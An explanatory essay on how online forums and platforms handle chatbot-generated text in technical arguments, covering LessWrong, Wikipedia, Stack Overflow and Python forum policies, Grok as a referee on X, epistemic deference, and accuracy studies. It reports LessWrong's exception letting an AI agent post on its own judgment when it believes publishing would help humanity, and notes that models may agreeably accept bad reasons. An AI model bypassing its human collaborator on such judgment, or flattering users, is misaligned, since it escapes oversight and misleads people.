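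Wiles had found the proof that Claude translated into Lean. Three months later, Anthropic published a proof whose central argument a model had found itself. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. Some operators preserve a smaller space, meaning they map it into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. Mathematicians had asked whether every operator that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor must preserve a smaller space, even in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles both make sense. The paper constructs an operator that preserves none. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

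Anthropic released a Lean version of the proof with the paper, so anyone could check it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself did so. The site rebuilt the proof in isolation, without running the scripts that came with it, and checked it with three separate kernels, the programs that accept or reject each step. The kernels are written in C++, Rust and Lean, and all three accepted the proof. The site also confirmed that the proof doesn't use `sorry`, a command that lets an author leave a step unproved, and that it assumes only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

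A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Here a mistake would have been easy to miss, because mathematicians had known for decades that the answer is no in some Banach spaces, a wider class of spaces that have lengths but not necessarily angles. A proof about one of those would have passed all three kernels and added nothing new. Go Check Yourself therefore traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. Somebody still has to do this by hand for each proof, but reading a statement takes much less time than reading a proof, and none of these checks depends on who found the argument.

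### Cheap and costly claims

Most claims in online arguments don't come with a proof that a computer can check, but many are still easy to test. A reader can find out in a minute whether a library contains a certain function or whether a program crashes on a given input. It is also easy to test the claim that Dana's counter can lose updates, but the claim that it never does is hard to test because no run of the program can prove it.

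Claims about speed are easy to check only when they are narrow. If a poster claims that one sorting method is faster than another on a particular file and computer, a reader who has that file and computer can time both methods. Whether the method is faster in general depends on the processor, the size of the data, the compiler version and whatever else the computer is doing. Even after days of testing, a reader would know only about the cases tested.

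Claims about history are slower to check. Suppose a chatbot explains why Java's designers didn't make `count++` atomic on volatile variables. The explanation may sound sensible, but to find out whether the designers really thought that, a reader must search old mailing lists and design notes, and the designers may have disagreed with one another. Design advice may be the hardest to check. A team that follows a chatbot's advice to split a large program into several smaller ones may need years to find out whether the advice was good, and it will never see how the project would have gone otherwise.

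In the discussion among internet standards writers, one participant agreed with FRR's policy for code, but not for documents that may become contractual requirements or end up in intellectual property disputes. Nobody can test a document by running it, and even code is only partly testable, since a change that passes every test may still be hard for the next programmer to understand.

Posters can make checking easier. In his draft, Peyton Jones expected contributors to spend significantly more time on a change than reviewers would need to read it. Trygubenko pointed out that reviewers can't observe this time, and that someone can work for days on a change that is still hard to review. He wanted each change to come with an explanation, the reasons for its design and suitable tests. Tom agreed that typing doesn't measure quality, but still thought that contributors should put in more effort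 than reviewers.

When a claim takes a long time to check and comes with nothing to make checking easier, its origin can be a fair reason to leave it unchecked. Gwern, in *llm acceptable use policy*, calls a comment a gift from its readers as well as its author, because they read it believing that the author tried. Suppose a Wikipedia editor has an hour to check thirty long comments that take ten minutes each. The editor can reasonably choose the six on which a person seems to have worked hardest, just as they might start with a known expert. But the editor has learned nothing about whether the other 24 are true, and would commit the genetic fallacy by calling them false because of their origin.

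A reader who can test a claim in a minute saves almost nothing by asking who wrote it. When checking takes longer, it is still hard to judge how much effort the author made. In the Julia dispute, one participant called a requirement for mainly human-written contributions "a useful filter", and asked why others should spend time on a proposal that its author had not thought worth writing. The author answered that the proposal had taken a lot of effort. Readers couldn't see that effort in the text, and such a filter will turn away some careful work.

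## The case for allowing answers that the poster has checked and labelled

Readers can't see how much effort went into a text, but its author can tell them. Some people would therefore let others use a chatbot in an argument as long as they say so, check the result and take responsibility for it as they would for their own words. This would allow the answer that someone spent an hour testing, which Stack Overflow deletes. It would still exclude Dana's line about the counter, because Dana named the chatbot but checked nothing.

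### Adopt the text or ask first

In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Alex Martsinovich proposes a rule of etiquette that people may pass on a chatbot's output only if they have adopted it as their own or the recipient has explicitly agreed to receive it. Like Brooks, Martsinovich argues that readers could once take a text as a sign that somebody had spent time on it. People who pass on generated text under their own names still give that impression, which is false unless they have thought the text through.

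Martsinovich finds "I asked ChatGPT and this is what it said" horribly rude, but has no objection to someone who mentions a helpful chat and offers to send the log. The offer lets the other person decide whether to read it. That is harder on a public forum, where a poster can't ask hundreds of readers for consent. Martsinovich also admits that people could argue at length about what it means to adopt a text.

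A poster can label a chatbot's answer without taking responsibility for it. Tom Bedor, in *human attention and human effort*, recalls proposing a design to a teammate, who had an AI criticise it and forwarded the result with the warning "I didn't read this, so it might not be entirely accurate". Bedor wondered why the document should be worth reading for him but not for his teammate. He still sends colleagues generated text when it is useful, but he labels it and adds his own commentary.

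On the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Nogueira and Rein of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology argued in 2024 that academic authors should disclose their use of chatbots but never cite a chatbot as a source. They compare the disclosure to a declaration of conflicts of interest, whereas a citation should lead readers to whoever made a claim. If an author quotes page 162 of an edition of Darwin, readers can open the book and hold Darwin responsible for the sentence. They can't look up a chatbot's reply in the same way, and a reference to "OpenAI" would imply that the company had made the claim. Nogueira and Rein also feared that an accepted form of citation would make it respectable to copy a chatbot's text word for word.

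Dana's "ChatGPT says it is safe" is a citation in this sense. If a chatbot leads someone to a passage in the Java specification, Nogueira and Rein would have them cite the specification and mention the chatbot as a tool.

### LessWrong's written policy

LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write long posts about reasoning and AI, adopted a detailed policy on AI-generated text in March 2025, after its moderators saw more and more posts that looked generated. Gwern had already suggested that people should have to improve generated text before posting it, unless they were posting it as a sample.

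LessWrong's moderators required writers who used AI to add significant value beyond what it had produced, meet a high standard of quality and vouch for everything in the result. As a rough guide, writers were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or six minutes on a 300-word answer. Six minutes is long enough to notice that an argument doesn't follow, but hardly long enough to run a test and look up several references. The moderators separately told writers to leave out any information they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. They also ruled out the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

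Writers could include unedited chatbot text in a collapsible section, which readers click to open. They had to label the section and make sure that the post made sense without it. They then didn't need to edit the text or worry about its quality, so they could, for example, share the transcript of a conversation that had helped with their research. This comes close to the consent that Martsinovich wants, since only readers who click have to read the text. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, also asks people to label generated text in discussions and collapse it.

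LessWrong's writers could also quote poor chatbot text if the text itself was the subject of analysis and a person's words couldn't easily have replaced it. They had to mark it as a quotation and explain how they had generated it, including the model and the prompt. The rest of the post also had to say something of substance. For example, a member could quote Gemini's account of the greater-toothed pademelon to show how a chatbot invents details, but couldn't rely on Gemini for facts about marsupials.

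The moderators also addressed AI agents that might read the policy. An agent may post only under an existing human account, with a human collaborator who puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it. The moderators made an exception for an agent that has information not widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

By March 2026 LessWrong had revised its rules for people. The moderators admitted that by ruling out the stereotypical LLM style they had in effect banned LLM writing, and that they had enforced this mostly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against existing ones. Writers must now put generated text in a block headed with the model's name, including text that a model has substantially edited or that a person has edited after a model wrote it. Code and text that a model has only lightly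 edited are exempt. The site automatically rejects a post if a detection program rates too much of the text outside these blocks as generated. First-time writers may not use generated text at all.

The moderators also changed their reasons. They now argue that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it would be a poor answer to say that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident. Another moderator cared more about a different promise, that the author finds each statement interesting enough to be worth a reader's time.

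Under the revised rules, writers must label text that a model generated, but not a claim that they got from a model and put in their own words. Dana could ask ChatGPT about the counter, write "volatile makes this safe" without help, and post it with no label. Someone who had a model rewrite a correct argument at length would need a label. A LessWrong member asked the moderators to require a flag on unverified facts from a model. Another member replied that people had always been able to do bad research with Google. In a technical argument, the flag would be more useful than the label on wording because it would show readers which claims need checking.

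### The Python and Open Robotics forums

Members of the Python forum discussed a similar rule in 2023, in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. According to the member who drafted it, most people had roughly agreed that posters should disclose the source of any substantial content they hadn't written themselves and check it for basic accuracy. The draft covered text copied from websites as well as from chatbots. That turned out to be useful, because the user whose ChatGPT answer had started the discussion later reposted other people's old Stack Overflow questions with a link to a spam site, and the moderators banned the account. Some members opposed any use of LLMs and others urged the drafter to wait, so the forum hadn't adopted the draft at that point.

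In one case, a new user argued that the Python trademark was invalid and included a marked quotation from ChatGPT on the law. One member thought this was no different from writing "here's what Google told me". Another agreed, because ChatGPT had supplied only general background and the user had drawn the mistaken conclusion. The label helped because readers could see which part came from the chatbot and which from the user. Nogueira and Rein would still object that a chatbot is not a source for a point of law.

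GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, gave its users similar advice, which a member copied into the Python thread. Users must take personal responsibility for what they post, revise it in their own voice and use their expertise to verify that an answer works. *LLVM AI tool policy* proposes that contributors to LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, read and review all generated code or text before asking anyone else to. Contributors remain its authors and should be able to answer questions about it. Neither passage calls for a label, so GitHub and LLVM rely on the poster's check alone.

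In 2026, *Do we want bots talking here?* polled members of the Open Robotics forum, where people discuss software for robots, on whether to restrict bots. It defined a bot as any automated output that no person had reviewed or backed, which excluded text that someone had produced with an LLM and edited to express their own ideas. One member replied that they couldn't tell whether a machine translation into a language they didn't know was correct. A developer who speaks only Italian, for example, can check the Italian original but can't vouch for the English version. The proposal from the Julia forum to post the original beside the translation would solve this, because the poster would vouch only for the original.

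Another member considered it acceptable to use a chatbot for proofreading, translation, summaries of long documents, and drafts that a person then reviews and edits. The same member rejected posts obviously copied from a chatbot and the use of an LLM to argue for you in the comments. This is stricter than the Python draft, under which a poster could presumably use generated text to argue after checking and crediting it.

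### A checked and labelled answer about the Java counter

Suppose Milo uses a chatbot to argue that Dana's counter is unsafe. After checking the result, Milo might post this:

> `volatile` doesn't make `count++` safe. The increment reads the value, adds one and writes it back, and another thread can change `count` between the read and the write. In the program below, two threads each add 1,000,000. I ran it ten times with Java 21 on an eight-core laptop, and the total never passed 1,500,000. With `AtomicInteger` it was 2,000,000 every time. Chapter 17 of the Java specification lists the volatile read and the volatile write as separate actions. ChatGPT wrote the first version of the program and pointed me to the chapter. I've read both, and I fixed the program, which printed the total before the threads had finished.

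The last sentence is more useful than "I checked this" alone. If the program printed too early, it would show a low total even when the counter was safe, and Milo would have reached the right conclusion from a worthless test. Readers who know this mistake can tell that Milo understood the program, and they can confirm it from the code.

If Milo deleted the sentence that mentions ChatGPT, the argument would be just as strong. Readers have to trust Milo only about the ten runs, which they can repeat. The label matters more for claims Milo hasn't checked. If ChatGPT had also said that the same bug is common in banking software, Milo should have found evidence for it or left it out. Milo could also put the full conversation in a collapsible section, so readers could see whether the prompt had led ChatGPT towards an answer.

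Dana could not have written an honest post of this kind supporting the opposite claim, because running the test on an ordinary modern laptop would have shown that updates went missing. Dana would have learned this before anyone else had to spend time on it. This is the best reason to make people check before they post, but the benefit depends on what they count as a check.

### Whether posters really check

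Some posters do only a token check. According to the Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026), people who proposed changes to the programming language Rust included the line "Verification: git diff --check" in their descriptions. That command looks for stray spaces and leftover marks from merging files, but it can't show whether the code works.

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used LLMs for their edits and mostly meant well. The researchers found them through a project page, referrals, and messages to editors who seemed to be using LLMs. Eleven spoke for about an hour each, and five answered by email. The editors had made anywhere from about ten edits to more than 159,000. The researchers grouped their answers by theme.

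The experienced editors said they judged whether the output improved the article, checked it against sources and rewrote it to suit Wikipedia's style. The editor with the most edits checked every word, looked up phrases on the web and sometimes asked friends. Newcomers used LLMs to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they had to judge text on matters they hadn't yet learned. One newcomer tried to sort the good parts of an answer from the bad, but said that even after several readings, "I do not know whether it is needed or not". This editor saw the problem only after someone else pointed it out. An editor with 20 years' experience predicted that a new user would "just accept, accept, accept the edit".

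The study can't show how common any of this is, as the researchers acknowledge, and they left out editors who avoid LLMs. Only about five of the 16 editors were newcomers, and some of the harshest remarks about newcomers came from veterans. The researchers also relied on editors' accounts of their own work and didn't grade the edits. Some of the veterans' methods sound weak. One compared the answers of several chatbots, which may share a mistake. Another felt more capable of editing medical and legal articles after an LLM had simplified the material, but may not have been more accurate.

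Still, the newcomers' difficulty is a serious problem for any rule based on vouching. Dana could spend six minutes carefully checking a pasted explanation of `volatile`, miss the false step because Dana already believes it, and then sincerely vouch for the answer.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors debated banning generated text from articles. The Slop, a news site written by a model, quotes one of them, NicheSports, as saying that almost nobody reviews generated text well enough to meet Wikipedia's content policies, "but most think that they do". This is one editor's impression, unsupported by any count, but LessWrong's moderators had come to a similar view. One had been surprised by how badly people judged whether they really stood behind a text. Long-standing members with high scores made this mistake less often than new ones, but still too often.

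The closest thing to a count is Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through a detection program, which flagged 178 as containing generated text. About half of the staff spent a month checking those. Only 7 per cent had invented sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that were missing from the real, relevant sources cited for them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The people who added these articles either hadn't read the sources or hadn't compared them with the text. The sample probably makes checking look rarer than it is, because an editor who checked every claim and rewrote the text would be less likely to trigger the detector.

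Staff at Wiki Education concluded that verifying such articles would take them far longer than researching and writing them from scratch. So for an encyclopedia article, an honest check may take more time than the chatbot saves. The counter is much easier to check, because Milo can test the claim in a minute.

Wiki Education no longer relies on contributors' word that they have checked generated text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), its July update, describes how staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. Staff consider the text allowable if the contributor can do this, so sincerely believing that they checked is not enough. The flagged share of new content in the student programme has fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10 per cent, although staff can't tell how much generated text the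 detector misses.

### Whether labels reward concealment

Labelling an answer may count against an honest poster. In a comment on Nogueira and Rein's article, a researcher described reviewing a paper whose authors had disclosed that they used AI to polish their writing and find literature. The researcher's first reaction was to reject it. While writing a snarky review, the researcher began to wonder how thoroughly people search the literature, and who would have known about the AI use if the authors hadn't disclosed it.

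On LessWrong, the AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that readers would take a labelled block to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". Nanda had dictated or drafted several popular posts with heavy help from an LLM and then edited them. He wrote that if the rules had required him to label them, he would have broken the rules or published elsewhere. Another member half-jokingly welcomed the blocks as a way to know whom to ignore. The moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine without labels, which eased his worry but left other writers to guess which posts needed them.

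The Wikipedia editors in the interview study had similar experiences. Other editors quickly spotted and rejected newcomers' generated text. One veteran won praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done, and another said nobody had noticed his generated text because he edited it so heavily. Wikipedia's advice page on large language models tells editors to disclose LLM use in the note attached to each edit, but a skilled editor has little to gain by doing so. In the March 2026 debate, GreenLipstickLesbian similarly objected that the ban gave people a reason to lie about using AI.

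LessWrong's moderators tried to make it easier for writers to be honest about generated text by making the label discreet. They set the text in a slightly different font, so that curious readers could find out where it came from without everyone else noticing. Several members complained that they couldn't see the difference, and one nearly accused the announcement of breaking its own rule because they had missed that part of it was labelled. A more obvious label would help readers more, but it would also discourage writers from using it.

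The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, first asked authors to disclose generated text at the top of a post. Some authors added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have substantially edited and endorsed it. In July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", which a detection program assigns and authors can dispute. Authors can no longer gain by leaving out the label, unless they can fool the program. But a program that estimates who wrote the text can't detect whether anyone checked it, so readers learn where the text came from but no longer get the poster's word that someone checked it.

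Nogueira and Rein offer a different reply, comparing a norm about chatbots to the rule against citing papers one hasn't read. Nobody can enforce that rule, but scholars know that if they break it they may cite a paper wrongly and be exposed. Nogueira and Rein expect peer pressure to support a norm about chatbots in the same way. A forum member who writes "I've checked this" above a wrong answer would lose more credibility than one who had promised nothing. That deters people who post under a lasting name, but not someone like the spammer on the Python forum, who can open another account.

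## The case for using a chatbot as referee

Rules about checking and labelling rely on the person who posts, who may be careless or sincerely mistaken. Some people would rather let a chatbot settle the argument. On X, users tag Grok underneath a dispute and ask "Who is right?" It is often sensible to accept a verdict because of its source, as patients do when they accept a doctor's diagnosis, usually without following the reasoning. People who judge a claim only by its content would object that a verdict proves nothing just because a chatbot gave it.

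Suppose two programmers disagree about how a little-used database setting behaves after a power failure. Nobody else in the thread has used it, so the others will probably vote for whichever explanation sounds better, and an expert may never turn up. A chatbot can search the manual and the source code within minutes. Models are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and have solved open problems in mathematics, so a good one may well know more about the setting than anyone present. It doesn't get tired, and it has no pride at stake in which programmer is right. The two programmers can also agree on the wording of the question, which makes it harder for either to steer the reply.

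The claim that a chatbot has no stake in the quarrel doesn't always hold. Elon Musk controls both X and the company that makes Grok, so Grok is hardly a neutral judge of an argument about Musk or his businesses. A dispute about a database setting doesn't raise that problem.

### When it makes sense to defer

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to take an AI system's word over one's own judgment or an expert's. He uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority. A source is an authority for someone on a subject if it is in a much better position to know about that subject and is able and prepared to help, and if the person correctly believes this. Authority is therefore relative to the person, so Milo might be an authority on Java for Dana but not for Jeremy Manson. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify because authority depends on reliability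 and doesn't require beliefs.

The main argument for deferring completely to a chatbot is the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no questions about a programming language right, and a forum user gets 70 right, with unrelated mistakes. The two will disagree on about 32 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 28 or 29 of them. If the user always accepts the chatbot's answer, they get 95 right. If they stick to their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they get about 82 right. They can beat 95 only if they can tell which three or four disagreements the chatbot got wrong.

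Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. Users may assume that a system with a good record has taken everything into account, and so discard a relevant fact that it was never given. People who rely on a system for most of their information may not notice when it misleads them. And someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output no longer understands why they believe it. This last objection has less force against chatbots than against a program that only labels X-ray images, because a chatbot can give an argument that readers can follow.

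Lange thinks people should defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but reconsider if the question falls outside the area where it has done so, or if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors. They should also reconsider if a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees, or if they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

Suppose a chatbot ruled for Dana in the dispute about the Java counter. Milo should not defer, because Manson disagrees with the ruling and Milo has a test in which updates went missing. If the chatbot ruled for Milo, Dana would have no such grounds for resisting. The same rule rightly leads to different advice for the two of them, since only Milo has any evidence.

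The exception for overlooked reasons is easy to abuse, because almost anyone who loses an argument thinks the judge missed something. Lange suggests giving the system the reason and asking it to reassess. This may fail with a chatbot, since a model that tends to agree with its user could accept a bad reason as readily as a good one. The exception for conflicting authorities also comes up often on forums, whenever the two sides' chatbots disagree and neither has the better record.

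According to Lange, few current systems qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when a reason for doubt applies. He thinks some medical imaging programs come close, because they do one job, undergo clinical testing and work alongside doctors who can question an odd result. His paper relied on a 2024 survey in which AI struggled with competition-level mathematics. Models have improved greatly since, so accuracy is a smaller obstacle now. The other two conditions are still hard to meet on a forum, because a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and people arguing over a database setting rarely know how often it is right about databases.

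### What people ask Grok to do

X is the largest public trial of using a chatbot as referee. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok, with its replies, from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could call it into threads. They used another model, Google's Gemma 3, to sort the requests by purpose and topic. Two research assistants also sorted 500 of the requests and agreed with the model reasonably often but far from always, so the share of requests in each category is approximate.

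Users made almost 80 per cent of the requests to Grok in reply to an existing post. About 37 per cent of requests asked for general information, such as who was in a picture. Another 18 per cent asked Grok to verify something, typically with "Is this true?", and 12.5 per cent fell into a category the researchers call debate, which includes "Who is right?" but also requests for arguments to use against an opponent. So at most about three requests in ten asked for anything like a ruling.

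About 77 per cent of the Grok users in the sample made only one request. Those who came back used it for debate in 19 per cent of their requests, compared with 10 per cent for one-time users.

Grok's median reply time was under three minutes, although users typically summoned it about five hours after a thread began. It still usually answered before a Community Note appeared. Volunteers write these corrections, and X displays them under a post once raters who usually disagree have found them helpful. Half of the displayed notes took more than 21 hours to appear. In 86 per cent of the cases where a note appeared, somebody had already asked Grok about the post.

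Few people saw Grok's replies. X showed the median reply 44 times, and it got no likes, reposts or replies. A sports referee rules in front of the whole crowd, but Grok's ruling mostly reaches the person who asked for it, and other readers of the argument may never learn of it.

Few of these arguments were technical. Bobek and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the exchanges touched on politics, 36 per cent on entertainment and 22 per cent on science. An exchange could have several topics, and the researchers had no separate category for technology. A later sample of requests for verification did have one, and fewer than 4 per cent of the posts fell into it, although the keyword sorting left about 40 per cent without a clear topic. So the exchanges on X are good evidence of how people use a public referee, but they can't show how well one would judge an argument about code.

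### Grok's verdicts and sources

Wack and Warren (2026) collected that later sample for *Fact-check?*. It consists of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". They left out requests about replies and about posts that had since disappeared. They recovered 30,390 of Grok's answers to the remaining requests, and in 23,572 of those (78 per cent) Grok called the post true or false. Most of the others gave a mixed verdict, and Grok seldom declined to judge. Half of the answers arrived within 59 seconds.

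A verdict of "false" within a minute helps someone who wants a ruling, but readers need sources to check it. Only 30 per cent of the Grok answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and 10 per cent gave no evidence. Most readers therefore had to trust Grok or search for themselves.

Wack and Warren also found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called the post true about half the time. X's rules allow Community Notes to show only notes that call a post misleading, and professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations. Grok has an advantage here because it answers whatever people ask, so it can publicly support someone whose accurate post draws many doubters.

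A chatbot is less useful as a referee if its verdicts are wrong. Wack and Warren used Grok's verdicts to sort posts into true and false, but they also had a rival system, Perplexity, judge a sample of the posts. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. Wack and Warren also cite a study in which Renault, Mosleh and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. An older version of Grok, Grok 3, agreed with a fact-checker on 58 per cent of them, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59 per cent.

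Grok matched the professionals about as well as they matched each other, and it took a minute, so supporters of using a chatbot as referee can fairly call this a good result. But if professionals agree on only three posts in five, agreement with one of them is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Many of the posts presumably mixed facts with opinion or left out context. Technical questions more often have checkable answers, so it should be easier to find out whether a chatbot judges them well.

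Some users who ask a chatbot a question aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the requests by sincerity, and it classified about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person they are replying to. Writing "@grok is this true?" under an opponent's post casts doubt on it before Grok answers, without making a claim the opponent could refute.

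### Fewer insults

Tagging a bot may also protect the person who does it from personal attacks. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. All of them replied to posts repeating false claims on five heated subjects, such as vaccines and climate change, and Caramancion randomly picked ten of each kind for each subject. Within 24 hours, 36 of the self-written corrections had received at least one reply attacking the person rather than the argument, while none of the corrections involving Grok had.

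The gap is far too wide to be chance, but it doesn't show that Grok calmed anyone down. Caramancion didn't assign people to use Grok, and those who did may differ from those who wrote their own corrections. He also counted questions to Grok, such as whether a claim was true, as corrections. Asking a question is milder than telling a stranger that they are wrong, with or without a bot. He included only corrections that had received a reply, and Grok's own answer could presumably count as one. The Grok group may therefore contain exchanges that no other person joined, whereas somebody had replied to every human correction. The tiny audiences that Bobek and colleagues measured make this more likely.

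If the effect is real, it is probably because someone who tags Grok doesn't vouch for the reply, so opponents have nobody to blame for it. That could help a newcomer who is afraid to correct a more senior programmer.

### Jimmy Wales and the rejected draft

In July 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a modest version of the referee on his user talk page, as 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported that August. Volunteers had rejected a draft article years earlier, and somebody had improved and resubmitted it but got the same standard message. Wales couldn't tell what was wrong with the draft, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice, which he thought was "pretty good". He proposed that the tool volunteers use to send rejections might add a note written by AI, because volunteers didn't have time to write a personal reply to every newcomer.

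Other editors found mistakes in the advice. ChatGPT recommended press releases from Harvard Business School, although Wikipedia doesn't accept press releases as evidence that a subject deserves an article. It confused that requirement with verifiability and with the rule on how much space to give minority views. It also recommended a source that wasn't in the draft. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) describes this source as nonexistent, but if it was real, recommending it was hardly a mistake, since a rejected draft often needs new sources. Recommending press releases was a more serious mistake, because a newcomer who followed that advice would probably get a third rejection.

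Editors rejected the proposal, and one called it the "antithesis of Wikipedia". Another worried that newcomers would take the advice as an accurate account of the rules. Even if the advice were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, "they will learn a skewed version of our policies" and might repeat it to others. Wales had missed the errors, so a newcomer would probably miss them too.

But the editors compared the chatbot's advice with a correct explanation, whereas the newcomer had received only a form letter. Human reviewers also misapply rules, and neither side counted how often. A commenter on Slashdot thought the test unfair, because ChatGPT could have given useful feedback if someone had included Wikipedia's policies in the prompt. On the forum network Lemmy, brucethemoose thought language models suited work such as flagging spam for editors to review, where a mistake does little harm.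 He did not think a general chatbot was suited to advising readers who assume it knows the context. In Lange's terms, the editors had found that the question was outside the area where the chatbot had proved reliable. The case for relying on a tool would be stronger if volunteers had tested it on a thousand past rejections.

In *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, from June 2026, Wales told AFP that newer models invented less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". He would not let AI edit articles directly, though he thought it could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

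### Stack Overflow's own chatbot

Stack Overflow bans users from posting generated answers, but since December 2025 the company that runs it has offered its own chatbot, AI Assist, on the main site. That month a user asked the staff how AI Assist fit with the Help Center's reasons for the ban. The user accepted that the company had done something about one reason, poor citation of sources, but thought it had ignored the others, because AI Assist gives generated text to people who expect human answers and could use a chatbot elsewhere.

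One user replied that the policy exists to keep generated text separate from human answers, not to remove it from the site. That explains why AI Assist doesn't break the ban, but it answers the charge of inconsistency less well, because the moderators originally banned generated text for being unreliable. Another user thought it practically impossible to enforce a rule against posting chatbot answers because of their poor quality while advertising a chatbot.

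In its announcement, Stack Overflow (2025) explained that developers had changed how they look for information, and that many newcomers struggled with the site's rules or worried about asking a duplicate question. The people it interviewed wanted answers they could trust without switching between tools. Early versions of AI Assist began with a model's answer and added related posts. The tool now first searches the company's sites for answers that people wrote and shows the best ones with credit to their authors. It then uses a model to "audit" them for completeness and alternatives, and to fill any gaps from the model's own knowledge. Ash Zade, a product manager, described the result as "human content augmented by AI content".

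This design answers part of the complaint. Visitors can see which words came from a person and follow the link to the original, with its votes and comments, which a pasted answer rarely allows. However, no person vets the model's additions, or its judgment that a human expert's answer is incomplete. The company reported that its changes had made replies at least 35 per cent faster, but gave no figure for how often the audit was right. For technical arguments, that accuracy figure would be more informative than anything from X, since the company says three-quarters of the conversations among its most active users are highly technical.

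Stack Overflow doesn't treat the chatbot as the final judge. Its press release, *AI for Developers, by Developers*, invites people to ask the community when they want to verify a generated answer. Users who do this break no rule if they write the question themselves, and they at least admit to being unsure, unlike someone who posts a chatbot's text as a solution. But the volunteers who answer will again be checking generated text, which is the work that the ban on posting it protects them from.

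## How much a pasted answer proves

Stack Overflow hasn't said how often its own chatbot is right. Researchers have measured how often other models answer technical questions correctly, and the rates vary widely between models. Even a high rate is weaker evidence for an answer quoted in a thread than it seems, because the poster chooses which reply to quote and how much of it.

### ChatGPT's record in 2023

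Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, a figure researchers were still citing in 2026. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The sample had similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, some popular and some that hardly anyone had read. They spent about 216 hours comparing ChatGPT's answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers and with documentation.

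The researchers' standard was strict, since one misused term was enough to make an answer incorrect, but most of the errors were more serious. ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54 per cent of the faulty answers, stated something false, such as a link that didn't exist, in 36 per cent, and given faulty code in 28 per cent. Errors appeared in 58 per cent of its answers to the least-read questions, compared with 45 per cent for popular ones. It also did worse on questions posted after its release.

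The study can't show that ChatGPT was worse than the people on the site, because the researchers judged its answers partly against the accepted human answers and didn't count the errors in those. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which Delile and colleagues found that 74 per cent of users' answers to privacy questions on Stack Overflow were accurate, against 71 per cent of ChatGPT's. Privacy is a narrow subject, but the comparison shows that human answers were often wrong too.

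Kabir and colleagues also showed pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, to 12 programmers, 11 of them students. Each had 20 minutes, and could search the web and run code but not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 per cent of the comparisons, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to spot 39 per cent of the incorrect answers. The researchers had included wrong ChatGPT answers to five of the eight questions, so the 77 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary use. The preference figure is also unreliable. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) found that developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 ratings, and that the correctness of the answers didn't explain their choices.

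### Newer models

Later studies used different questions and marking, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 52 per cent. Models have clearly improved on well-defined tasks. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave seven models 185 programming tasks and ran hidden tests on the code they wrote. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed 77.3 per cent of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed 98.9 per cent, or all but two. These tasks have a precise definition of success, which many forum questions lack. A model may also have seen an old question and its answer during training, so *StackEval* (2024) keeps a separate, regularly updated set of recent Stack Overflow questions.

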